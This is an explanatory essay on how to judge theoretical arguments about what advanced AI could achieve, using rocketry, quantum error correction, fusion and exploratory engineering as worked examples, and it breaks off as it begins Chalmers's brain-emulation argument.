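# Judging theoretical arguments about what advanced AI could achieve

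## What a feasibility argument claims and how it can be judged

A feasibility argument is an argument from accepted theory that some capability is or is not achievable, made before anyone can test it. Engineers argued this way about rockets long before one reached orbit, and physicists did so about quantum computers. Many beliefs about advanced artificial intelligence rest on the same kind of argument. Nobody has built a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks), so nobody can test what one could do. Anyone who thinks that such a machine could work out new physics from a few observations, or that no machine could ever match a human being, has to argue from physics, mathematics or examples in nature.

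Judging an argument of this sort starts with its conclusion, because people use the word "possible" for conclusions that need quite different support.

### Possibility, limit and attainability

A *possibility claim* is the claim that at least one physically possible system has the capability, for example that some machine could do everything a human mathematician does. It doesn't specify when the system could be built or what resources that would take. A *limit claim* is the claim that no system of a stated class can exceed some level of performance, such as the claim that no learning program that runs in a practical amount of time can be guaranteed to acquire human-like behaviour from examples. An *attainability claim* adds resources and a deadline to a possibility claim, for example that a company with a hundred billion dollars' worth of computers could have a machine mathematician within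 ten years.

A possibility claim is a "there exists" statement that some physically allowed system s has ability a(s) ≥ c, where c is the capability in question. A limit claim is a "for all" statement that every s in a class K has a(s) ≤ L. The two contradict each other only if the system in the possibility claim belongs to K and c is greater than L. Otherwise both can be true. For example, a machine mathematician might be physically possible even if no quick learning method is guaranteed to find one.

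What counts as evidence for a claim depends on its logical form. A single working example, called an *existence proof*, is enough to establish a possibility claim. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible while every human attempt was still failing. Those failures were evidence about attainability, meaning what people could do with the canvas, wood and engines of the day, but not evidence that physics forbade flight. Nor could anyone have used birds to predict when the first aeroplane would fly. A single counterexample refutes a limit claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove one. A rising trend in AI test scores is evidence about what laboratories will attain in the next few years, if the trend holds, but it can't be used to determine where the limit is or whether there is one.

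Attainability implies possibility, because nobody can build what physics forbids, but the reverse does not hold. Ordinary vocabulary makes this easy to miss, so *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, separates two senses of "buildable". In the broad sense, a design is buildable if it violates no known law of physics or chemistry and someone with the right tools could make it. In the narrower sense, engineers must also be able to reach it by foreseeable extensions of the technology they have.

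### Idealisation and its direction

Almost every feasibility argument contains an *idealisation*, an assumption that the analyst knows is false but makes so that the system is simple enough to analyse. Unlimited computation is a common one in the theory of AI. A false assumption can make an argument stronger, so some critics are too quick to dismiss a result as worthless because real computers are finite.

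Assuming unlimited computation makes a proof of what a program cannot do more general, but it makes a proof of what a program can do much less useful. Suppose an analyst proves that a program with unlimited computation still cannot guess the tosses of a fair coin more than half the time. The same limit applies to real programs, since they have less computation. Suppose the analyst instead proves that the unlimited program can play perfect chess by searching every line of play to its end. This proof is of almost no use to a chess programmer, because no physical computer could finish the search.

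To show that a design can work, an engineer has to assume conditions worse than the real ones, such as weaker materials, slower parts and more waste heat. If the design still performs, the real one should do at least as well. Each of these assumptions is *conservative*, meaning that it makes the conclusion harder to reach, so correcting it would strengthen the argument. Let a be the true performance, a₋ the performance under conservative assumptions and a₊ the performance under generous ones, so that a₋ ≤ a ≤ a₊. If a₋ reaches the target c, then a does too, and if a₊ falls short of c, so does a. Showing only that a₊ reaches c, or only that a₋ falls short of it, leaves the question open.

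Sometimes nobody can tell whether an idealisation makes an estimate too high or too low. For example, an economist who treats a whole economy as one firm leaves out both the friction of trade and the gains from competition, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. An assumption can also bias two different claims in opposite directions, as happens in the best-known method for arguing about machines that nobody can yet build.

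### Exploratory engineering

*Exploratory engineering* is Eric Drexler's name for analysing designs that known physics allows but present tools cannot build. Drexler, an engineer, proposed that factories of molecular machinery could one day assemble products atom by atom, and he needed a way to study such factories before anyone could make their parts. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Exploratory Engineering*, an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. Drexler gives the multistage rocket as a precedent in an extract that Futurismic reprinted in *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009).

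Drexler set out the rules in Appendix A of *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book on molecular machinery. The appendix is about reasoning that no experiment can yet confirm, and its first rule is to use only accepted theory. In a passage that Phoenix quotes at length in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, Drexler rejects outright any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. He also rejects any proposal without adequate substantiation, such as one that needs a material stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. A device that might well work is therefore excluded if its designer cannot show that it would. The stated aim is therefore modest: "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices."

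Safety margins serve the same aim. Drexler explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that the exploratory engineer picks designs that standard physics can model with confidence, rather than aiming for the best performance or for something a laboratory could make soon. In his designs, heat makes a typical part jitter by about a tenth of the displacement that the surrounding machine can tolerate.

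Having several designs for the same function is another source of confidence. A scientist with three rival theories does not know which is right, but an engineer with three candidate designs needs only one to work. This is presumably the idea behind the appendix entry headed "Unique answers (and confidence from 'uncertainty')". If each design has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so three designs at 50% each give 87.5%. If all three depend on the same doubtful estimate of friction, their chances are not independent, and the second and third add little.

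In the Foresight Institute's *Abrupt change, nonsense, nobels, and other topics* (1987), Drexler also advised readers to look for signs of intellectual care: qualified conclusions, acknowledged open questions, speculation distinguished from the rest, and review before publication. He thought that correct statements were poor evidence of a work's quality, since an author can copy them from a textbook, but that a pattern of clear, major errors was good evidence against it. He wrote that standards for judging "wild-sounding theoretical work" should be "strict, not loose".

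These rules exclude a good deal. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay defending the method, Szabo (1994) says it cannot cover wormholes, because the physics is too new, or dramatic breakthroughs in weather forecasting, because these would need scientific theories that do not exist yet. He likens the method to theoretical computer science, which studies what is easy, hard and impossible for any computer and leaves the building to others. He insists that the method's results concern what *can* happen, not what *will*.

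Phoenix, who was director of research at an organisation that studied molecular manufacturing and took its prospects seriously, proposes a strict standard for reviewing such work. Scientists can check the calculations and look for places where the designer has misapplied scientific theories. If they find no specific error, they should say "I don't know" and wait for engineers to try. The advice to look for specific errors is sound, and it gives critics a definite task. The rest goes too far, at least where Phoenix adds that a scientist who calls the technology unworkable without naming an error is probably behaving improperly. A reader can have good reason to doubt a long chain of reasoning without being able to say which step is weak, and the probability calculation below quantifies that doubt.

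The method also sets aside the difficulty of making the parts. Drexler favours stiff, strongly bonded structures because chemists can simulate them reliably, but he also says they will be among the hardest to synthesise. This choice is cautious when the claim is that a factory made of these parts would run, but optimistic when the claim is that somebody will build the factory by a given date.

### Hanson's critique

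The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes, thinks that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and agrees that physical law allows the factories. But he objects that someone can work out the engineering consequences of physical law and still know little about how fast anyone will acquire the capability. Drexler's conclusions fit a world in which technology keeps growing at its present rate for a few centuries until it meets the physical limits, and fit equally well one in which growth drops to a tenth of that rate and continues for millennia. Yet Drexler assumes in his later writing that the technology will arrive rather suddenly and perhaps soon, and the only support Hanson can find is that a finished molecular factory would work quickly. Hanson points out that jet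 aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, which hardly implied that the first industrial nation could conquer the world that fast.

Hanson himself guesses that the world came 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, which suggests that one to three centuries remain. A straight-line projection from his percentages leaves between about 63 and 243 years, so his guess is rough. He would presumably agree, since he asks for better estimates in the same paragraph.

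Readers who replied on Overcoming Bias mostly objected to the straight-line estimate. One thought it fair if human minds do all the work, but expected progress to accelerate if machine intelligence does a large part of it. Another judged that DNA origami, a technique for folding DNA strands into designed shapes, had increased the complexity of atomically precise structures about tenfold in a decade, and that the trend looked exponential. These are reasonable points about speed, but they concern research effort and past trends, which no calculation about molecular machinery contains, so they don't answer Hanson's main objection. The argument from machine intelligence also replaces one claim about attainability with another, because someone now has to say when AI will be able to do the work.

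### What a model can show about possibility

Philosophers of science call reasoning from a simplified model to a possibility *how-possibly explanation*. William Dray introduced the phrase in the 1950s for explanations that show how something could have happened, without claiming that it did happen that way. Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities is a common example. Schelling placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved any token that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Sharply divided neighbourhoods formed even though a modest share of similar neighbours was enough for a token to stay put. Although no real city is this simple, the model undermines the belief that segregation *must* come from strong prejudice. It does not show what caused the segregation of any actual city.

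How much such a model proves depends on what "possible" means. The philosophers Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish two meanings that scientists often conflate. Something is *epistemically* possible if nothing that people know rules it out, and *objectively* possible if the world itself allows it. Epistemic possibility is easy to establish, especially for a poorly understood subject like intelligence, because people know less that could rule a claim out. A model that merely contradicts nothing known shows only this kind of possibility. To show objective possibility, an analyst needs reasons to think that the model's assumptions could hold together in a real system. Drexler's rule against unsubstantiated devices is meant to supply such reasons. Many statements that superintelligence "could" do something don't specify which meaning is intended, and listeners assume the stronger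 one, objective possibility.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

A careful feasibility argument may still contain an unnoticed mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much this should matter. They were writing about catastrophic risk, in particular the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any calculated probability. An expert who calculates the probability of an event assumes that the argument is sound, but everybody else wants to know the probability without that assumption.

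Let X be the event or claim in question, and let A mean that the argument is sound. If X is true, then either it is true and the argument is sound, or it is true and the argument is flawed. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up: P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The other term splits in the same way, which gives

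P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument concludes that some AI capability is physically possible, with a probability of 0.99 if the argument is sound. A reader thinks the argument has a 0.7 chance of being sound and that, if it is flawed, the capability still has a 0.2 chance of being possible. For this reader, the overall probability that the capability is possible is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.693 + 0.06, or about 0.75.

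More precision inside the argument would hardly help. Raising 0.99 to 1 moves the answer from 0.753 to 0.76, while raising the reader's trust in the argument from 0.7 to 0.9 moves it to about 0.91. The 0.2 probability that the conclusion is true even if the argument is flawed also matters, though people tend to forget it. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a reader who finds a flaw should return to the probability that the other evidence supports, which is seldom zero.

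The answer also holds only for the X that the argument was about. If X were instead the claim that someone will build the system within twenty years, a sound argument from physics would not justify 0.99 or any other particular number. The reader would have to multiply 0.75 by the chance that someone builds the system in time, given that it is possible. If that chance is 0.3, the result is below 0.23.

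For limit claims the correction can be large. A proof that something is impossible gives P(X|A) = 0, but as Ord and colleagues point out, P(X) can still be greater than zero. The whole probability then comes from the second term. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a simple version of the rule. If someone is only 99% sure that an argument is sound, the argument can lower a probability by a factor of at most about a hundred, however small the probability it arrives at.

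### Where the error rates could come from

P(A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because nobody keeps statistics on how often feasibility arguments are sound. Ord and colleagues make it easier by splitting the estimate into whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model is adequate given the theory (M), and whether the calculation is correct (C). If the correctness of the calculation does not depend on the other two, P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C). For example, values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.92 give a P(A) of about 0.7. In a mathematical argument about AI, the theory is often a well-tested body of mathematics, and other people or a computer can check the proof. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the model's formal definitions capture what people mean by "learning" or "intelligence", and a correct proof does not raise P(M|T).

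In two of their historical cases, a calculation left out an important factor. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because their model omitted a reaction of lithium-7. The claim that it would yield at least 4 megatons was still correct, but the claim that it would yield no more than 8 was disastrously wrong, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies more heat. Because the error was in his theory, a wider safety margin on his measured quantities would not have accounted for radioactivity. Conservative assumptions protect against wrong values for the factors an analyst has included, but much less well against missing factors.

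The paper draws its numbers from neighbouring fields. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database were retracted. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and transcription. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. All of these figures date from 2008 or earlier, and none concerns AI. They make a P(A) of 0.9999 hard to defend, but they give no basis for choosing between 0.7 and 0.5.

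An argument's length is a better guide to its reliability. A safety analysis for the accelerator at Brookhaven had around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong, far more than the risk that the analysis reported. At 1% per step, which seems lenient for a speculative argument about future machines, a 30-step argument has only about a 74% chance of holding. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk of error, as alternative designs do for Drexler. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider because it has three layers of argument, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. They also recommend pitting the team that makes the assessment against a "red team" whose job is to demonstrate the danger.

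The probabilities in the formula ultimately depend on someone's judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment that compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, argues that this is normal in risk management. The probabilities people need are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to derive them from qualitative assessments. When doing nothing is also a choice, there is no alternative to using them. This is a fair defence of rough numbers, but 0.7 is still not a measurement, and a reader who uses 0.5 instead gets a result of about 0.6 rather than 0.75. The formula is still useful because it helps two people who disagree about the conclusion find out whether they disagree about the argument's soundness or about how likely the conclusion would be if the argument failed.

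### Five questions

The same questions apply to a rocket, a theorem about learning machines and a forecast of self-improving AI:

1. What kind of claim is it: possibility, limit or attainability? An argument may open with one and close with another.
2. What did the analyst idealise, and in which direction does each idealisation push for this particular claim?
3. Which step carries the conclusion? In a long argument most steps are usually routine, and a reviewer's time belongs to the one or two that are not.
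4. What practical constraint could break it? A practical constraint is a limit from data, time, cost, materials, error or institutions that the idealised analysis leaves out.
5. What observation would test it, and has anyone made that observation since?

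## Spaceflight and quantum computing, two arguments later put to the test

People who defend theoretical work on AI often point to rockets and quantum computers. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) notes that before Sputnik, researchers worked out what physical law implied for spaceflight, and that since the 1980s, others have designed algorithms for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. Both fields met serious objections from scientists. Engineers have since settled the argument about spaceflight, and experiments have settled part of the argument about quantum computing, so we can now check which steps of the reasoning were correct.

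### The rocket equation

A rocket accelerates by throwing gas backwards. If a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm of gas at speed vₑ relative to itself, its own speed rises by vₑ dm/m, because its gain in forward momentum equals the backward momentum of the gas. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives the equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published in 1903:

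Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁).

The derivation doesn't involve air, since the rocket pushes against its own exhaust. But a 1920 *New York Times* editorial denied that a rocket could work in a vacuum, according to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*.

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, and a rocket loses roughly 1.6 km/s to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so it needs about 9.4 km/s in total to reach orbit. The required mass ratio m₀/m₁ is e^(9.4/vₑ). Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed vₑ of about 3.0 km/s and a ratio of about 23. Hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.4 km/s and a ratio of about 8.5. Propellant therefore has to make up 96% of the kerosene rocket's mass at launch, or 88% of the hydrogen rocket's.

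Because exhaust speed appears in an exponent, a slow exhaust greatly increases the mass ratio a rocket needs. The American physicist Robert Goddard (1919) found that ordinary powder rockets had exhaust speeds of about 1,000 feet per second (0.3 km/s) and an efficiency of 2%. At that speed, the mass ratio for orbit would be about 25 trillion. Anyone who judged spaceflight by the rockets then available would have dismissed it, so Goddard also measured how much a new design could raise the efficiency.

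### Bickerton's objection

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired professor of chemistry, argued that no explosive held enough energy to send a projectile free of the Earth. Clarke (1962) reprints the passage in *Profiles of the Future*. A projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape, and Bickerton put the energy of one gram at that speed at 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500 calories per gram. He reasoned that even with nothing to carry, the explosive has a tenth of the energy it needs, so the proposal "appears to be basically impossible".

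Bickerton's arithmetic is right. At seven miles a second, or 11.3 km/s, the kinetic energy ½v² is about 15,200 calories per gram. Clarke finds two mistakes in the rest of the argument. One is the choice of nitroglycerine, which holds less energy per gram than kerosene and liquid oxygen. That is true, but a better fuel would not have been enough to answer Bickerton, since even hydrogen and oxygen release only a little over 3,000 calories per gram. The decisive mistake is assuming that the fuel has to escape along with the payload. Ten grams of explosive can give their energy to one gram of payload and stay behind. Clarke adds that when the Soviet probe Lunik II reached the Moon in 1959, most of its several hundred tons of propellant had never climbed more than a few miles.

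Clarke concludes that a pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine. The rocket equation gives a more exact figure. If all 1,500 calories per gram went into the exhaust's motion, the exhaust speed would be about 3.5 km/s, and reaching 11.3 km/s would take a mass ratio of about 24, or 23 pounds of fuel for each pound of everything else. This is more than ten because the exhaust also carries away energy. The equation was already 23 years old when Bickerton made his argument, and applying it to his own numbers shows that the rocket would be very hard to build but physically possible.

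Bickerton made a limit claim about objects that must carry their whole energy supply to the end of the journey, then applied it to rockets, which don't. Daniel reports in *By Rocket to the Moon* that the French aviation pioneer Robert Esnault-Pelterie explained the difference to a journalist in 1929, ruling out a projectile fired from a gun but saying that a rocket gets steadily lighter as its fuel burns. A reviewer could have found Bickerton's mistake without an experiment by asking where the fuel is when the payload reaches escape speed. Yet in 1935 the newspaper column *Random Notes* still repeated the figure of about 15,000 calories as an obstacle to reaching the Moon.

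### Staging

The rocket equation does pose a real difficulty. At a mass ratio of 23, the tanks, engines and payload together can make up only 4.4% of the launch mass. If the empty structure makes up 8% of a fuelled stage, a single kerosene stage is too heavy to reach orbit even without a payload.

*Staging* solves this by dropping empty tanks and engines on the way up, so the remaining fuel doesn't have to accelerate them. If two stages each supply 4.7 km/s, each needs a mass ratio of only e^(4.7/3.0), or about 4.8. After subtracting the structure, each stage can carry a load of about 14% of the mass it starts with. The first stage's load is the whole second stage with its payload, so the payload is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2% of the launch mass. A third stage would raise this to about 2.6%. *Dawn of the Space Age* (Harper, 1946) describes such a scheme, in which a "carrier" rocket releases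 a two-ton rocket and then parachutes back to Earth.

The conclusion depends on the 8%, which engineers could estimate. Nobody in the early twentieth century could build a large aerospace vehicle, but in the extract that Futurismic reprinted, Drexler points out that engineers already understood rocket propulsion and could calculate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well. The argument for orbital flight was strong because it used only quantities that people could measure on smaller objects.

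### Dates and costs

None of these calculations gave a date or a price, and the pioneers' predictions were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. According to *Shot at the Moon*, a 1924 newspaper report, Goddard planned to fire a rocket at the Moon the next summer. In March 1926 his first liquid-fuelled rocket flew for 2.5 seconds and rose 12.5 metres, as Wooster Physicists record. According to the Hauraki Plains Gazette's *Big Rocket to Moon* (1929), apparently based on the same interview with Esnault-Pelterie, he predicted experimental flights within five years. He reportedly thought practical space travel would have to wait until people could harness atomic energy, but chemical fuel turned out to be enough to reach the Moon.

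Clarke expected spaceflight to take longer than it did. In a novel written in 1947, he put crewed satellites in 1970 and the Moon landing in 1978, both nine years too late. He admits that he also underestimated the cost, and thinks the enthusiasts of the 1930s would have given up had they known that space vehicles would cost billions of dollars to develop. Sceptics also misjudged the timing. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible "for many years" and that the public should stop thinking about it. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957.

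### Shor's algorithm and the problem of noise

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers efficiently. RSA, a common encryption system, is secure only if factoring is hard, because anyone who can factor the numbers it uses can read the messages.

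To factor N, the algorithm takes a number g and uses the remainders when g, g², g³ and so on are divided by N. These repeat, and the length of the cycle can be used to find the factors. For N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 600-digit number, the cycle is much too long to list. A quantum computer can instead put a huge range of exponents into superposition and make them interfere, so that wrong cycle lengths mostly cancel out.

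In his original analysis, Shor assumed near-perfect components, which made the task look easier than it is. Any stray contact with the surroundings disturbs a superposition, a process called *decoherence*. If each operation fails with probability p, a run of n operations finishes without error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Breaking a standard RSA key takes billions of operations, but when p is one in a thousand, a run of 1,000 succeeds about 37% of the time and a run of 10,000 about 0.005% of the time.

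The physicist William Unruh calculated in 1995 how weakly a quantum computer would have to interact with its environment, and found the conditions severe, especially for long computations. In a 1996 article in *Physics Today*, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who worked with single atoms and photons, asked whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare. They expected experiments to teach physicists more about why a large machine would fail than about how to build one. They were right about computers without error correction. Engineers also couldn't use the usual remedy of keeping spare copies, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition.

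### The threshold theorem

Theorists found another remedy in 1995. A *quantum error-correcting code* spreads one *logical qubit* over many physical ones. The machine keeps measuring whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent, which shows where an error has probably occurred without revealing the stored information. The extra qubits and measurements also introduce errors.

According to the *quantum threshold theorem*, if the error rate p of each component is below some fixed threshold pₜₕ, error correction lets a machine run arbitrarily long computations with any desired reliability by using more qubits. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) dates the proof to 1996 and credits the theorem and error correction with easing early fears that quantum computing required unachievable control.

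For the surface code, which arranges qubits on a flat grid, the error rate of the logical qubit follows approximately

p_L ∝ (p/pₜₕ)^((d+1)/2),

where the *distance* d measures the size of the code. A code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at once, so it takes (d + 1)/2 to defeat it, which is where the exponent comes from. Raising d by two divides p_L by Λ = pₜₕ/p, the *error-suppression factor*. If Λ is above 1, errors fall exponentially as the code grows. If it is below 1, every enlargement makes the logical qubit worse. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) accordingly treats the threshold as the minimum that an experiment must reach before error correction becomes viable.

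Decoherence had been a general reason for pessimism, but laboratories could now measure it as an error rate. Theorists could also raise the error rate that a quantum computer could tolerate. Early schemes in which only neighbouring qubits interact had thresholds of 0.001% or lower, while the surface code's was about 0.75%. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put it between 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on the assumptions.

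A sceptic could accept the proof but still doubt its premises. In the simplest versions, these are that errors occur independently and that p does not rise as the machine grows. If one disturbance hits thirty neighbouring qubits together, a code designed for scattered errors can fail however low the average error rate is. Only a working device could show how often such disturbances occur.

### Experiments since 2024

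In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators ran surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a superconducting chip. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each increase in distance, reaching 0.143% per error-correction cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit held its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. These results confirmed the theorem's central prediction 28 years after the proof.

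Google Quantum AI then looked for correlated errors using a repetition code, which guards against only one type of error at a time and can therefore reach much greater distances on the same chip. The error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion cycles. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits, and the team could not explain why. An earlier chip had shown bursts every ten seconds and an error floor of about one in a million. The team attributed this to high-energy impacts and largely fixed it by redesigning the circuits. Correlated errors do occur, but so far engineers have been able to reduce them.

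Other groups have since crossed the threshold. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a system of 448 atoms, and Geo News' *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025) covers a Chinese superconducting chip with a distance-7 code. The strongest result so far comes from the company Quantinuum, which uses electrically charged atoms. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), Lavasani, Reed and colleagues report a suppression factor of about 12 and a logical error rate of about 5 in a million per cycle. The error rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

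The difference between a Λ of 2.14 and one of 12 greatly affects how many physical qubits a computation needs. Suppose the computation requires a logical error rate of one in ten billion and Λ stays constant as the codes grow. Starting from its distance-7 result, Google's design would need 22 more steps, to distance 51, and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Quantinuum's would need five more steps, to distance 17, and about 430 physical qubits per logical qubit.

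However, the machine used by Lavasani and colleagues is much slower than Google's chip, which completes a cycle in 1.1 microseconds. They say error-processing software that takes a few hundred microseconds is ten times faster than their machine's cycle, which implies a cycle of several milliseconds. A computation that takes five days with microsecond cycles would take more than 13 years if every cycle were a thousand times longer.

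These experiments also mostly tested memory. Steven Flammia, a physicist quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), called the result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether errors stay as rare in more complex operations. In a July press release, IBM (2026) announced a computation on 70 logical qubits with 468 T gates. A quantum computer needs this kind of operation for a real advantage, but protecting it from errors takes a lot of resources. Shor's algorithm would need billions of comparable operations to break a standard RSA key.

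### The cost of breaking a code

Resource estimates work out how large a machine the theory requires. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, calculated that 20 million physical qubits could break a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered the requirement to less than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. His exact figures were 897,864 qubits and 4.96 days, which he rounded up for safety. Both estimates assume a grid of qubits with an error rate of 0.1% per gate and a cycle of one microsecond.

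The twentyfold reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and codes. An estimate of this kind is an upper bound on what the task requires, since someone may always find a method that needs fewer qubits, so the 2019 figure was conservative. It would have been a mistake to read it as the limit claim that breaking RSA takes at least 20 million qubits.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, and later papers have changed them. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for a 2048-bit key on a machine that uses movable atoms as qubits. The 10,000 in its title is not an estimate for that key. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Londe (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting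 circuits that strongly suppress bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of qubit error. Londe assumes that bit flips never happen, which in practice means about one in a hundred years. If they happen about once an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. The lower estimates therefore shift part of the difficulty from building many qubits to building very good ones.

Nobody has yet built a machine that meets any of these specifications. The factoring records of September 2026 were set on ordinary hardware. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that an engineer factored an 862-bit number with about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes the factoring of an 896-bit number shortly afterwards. Neither quantum nor conventional computers can yet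 break 2048-bit keys.

The simplest theory had also left out *leakage*, in which a qubit leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 and spreads errors to its neighbours. Lavasani and colleagues found that pumping leaked atoms back into those states cut logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. Theorists knew about leakage, but nobody could have worked out from the threshold theorem how much of it a particular machine would have or how to fix it.

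### Why famous precedents mislead

Rocketry and quantum error correction show that people can reason correctly about machines decades before they can build them. They don't show how often such reasoning succeeds, because people choose precedents after seeing how they turned out. For example, Muehlhauser and Hibbard list Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturisation, pre-Sputnik astronautics, Alan Turing's theory of computers and quantum computing. The first three had already succeeded, and quantum computing was making progress. But they use the list to argue that theoretical study can reveal useful research directions, and they warn that their AI models may not lead to useful designs.

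The bias can be strong. Suppose one in five theoretical designs that look sound eventually works, and writers remember every success but only one failure in twenty. Out of 100 designs, they would remember 20 successes and 4 failures, so the method would appear to succeed 83% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but it wouldn't take much forgetting to make a poor record look good.

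Fusion power is another example. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. The argument that fusion power was possible was strong, since fusion powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs had already released its energy on Earth. In the same year the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well confined the fuel must be for a reactor to produce more energy than it uses. But hot plasma, the charged gas in which fusion takes place, turned out to be unstable and to leak heat from magnetic fields much faster than early designers expected. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California obtained about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. More than seventy years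 after Bhabha's forecast, no fusion power station supplies electricity. Lawson's criterion, like the threshold theorem, gave experimenters a definite number to aim for, but they still took over half a century to reach it.

The rocket equation allows a single-stage rocket to reach orbit, but a few percentage points of structural weight determine whether it can carry a payload. A hydrogen-fuelled stage needs a mass ratio of 8.5, which leaves 11.8% of the launch mass for structure and payload. If the structure makes up 8% of the fuelled stage, about 4% of the launch mass is left for payload, but at 12% nothing is left. NASA and Lockheed Martin began work in 1996 on the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable single-stage rocket. Its lightweight hydrogen tank failed in a ground test in 1999, and NASA cancelled the project in 2001 after the partners had spent more than a billion dollars.

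Stories about mistaken sceptics have the same bias. Clarke collected examples of scientists who wrongly called something impossible, and Bickerton is a striking one. Few people collect examples of scientists who rightly rejected perpetual-motion machines, because they don't make good anecdotes. A fair count would start with every design and every claim of impossibility that experts had published by some early date, and check how each one turned out, including those since forgotten.

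## The human brain as proof that machine intelligence is possible

Many people regard the human brain as an existence proof for machine intelligence, as birds were for flight. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, yet it enables people to prove theorems and design rockets. At least one arrangement of ordinary matter therefore has human-level ability. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the claim that a machine could match a brain needs further premises, which are harder to defend.

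### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), states the premises explicitly. By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. By *emulation* he means a simulation of the brain's internal workings that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. His argument runs:

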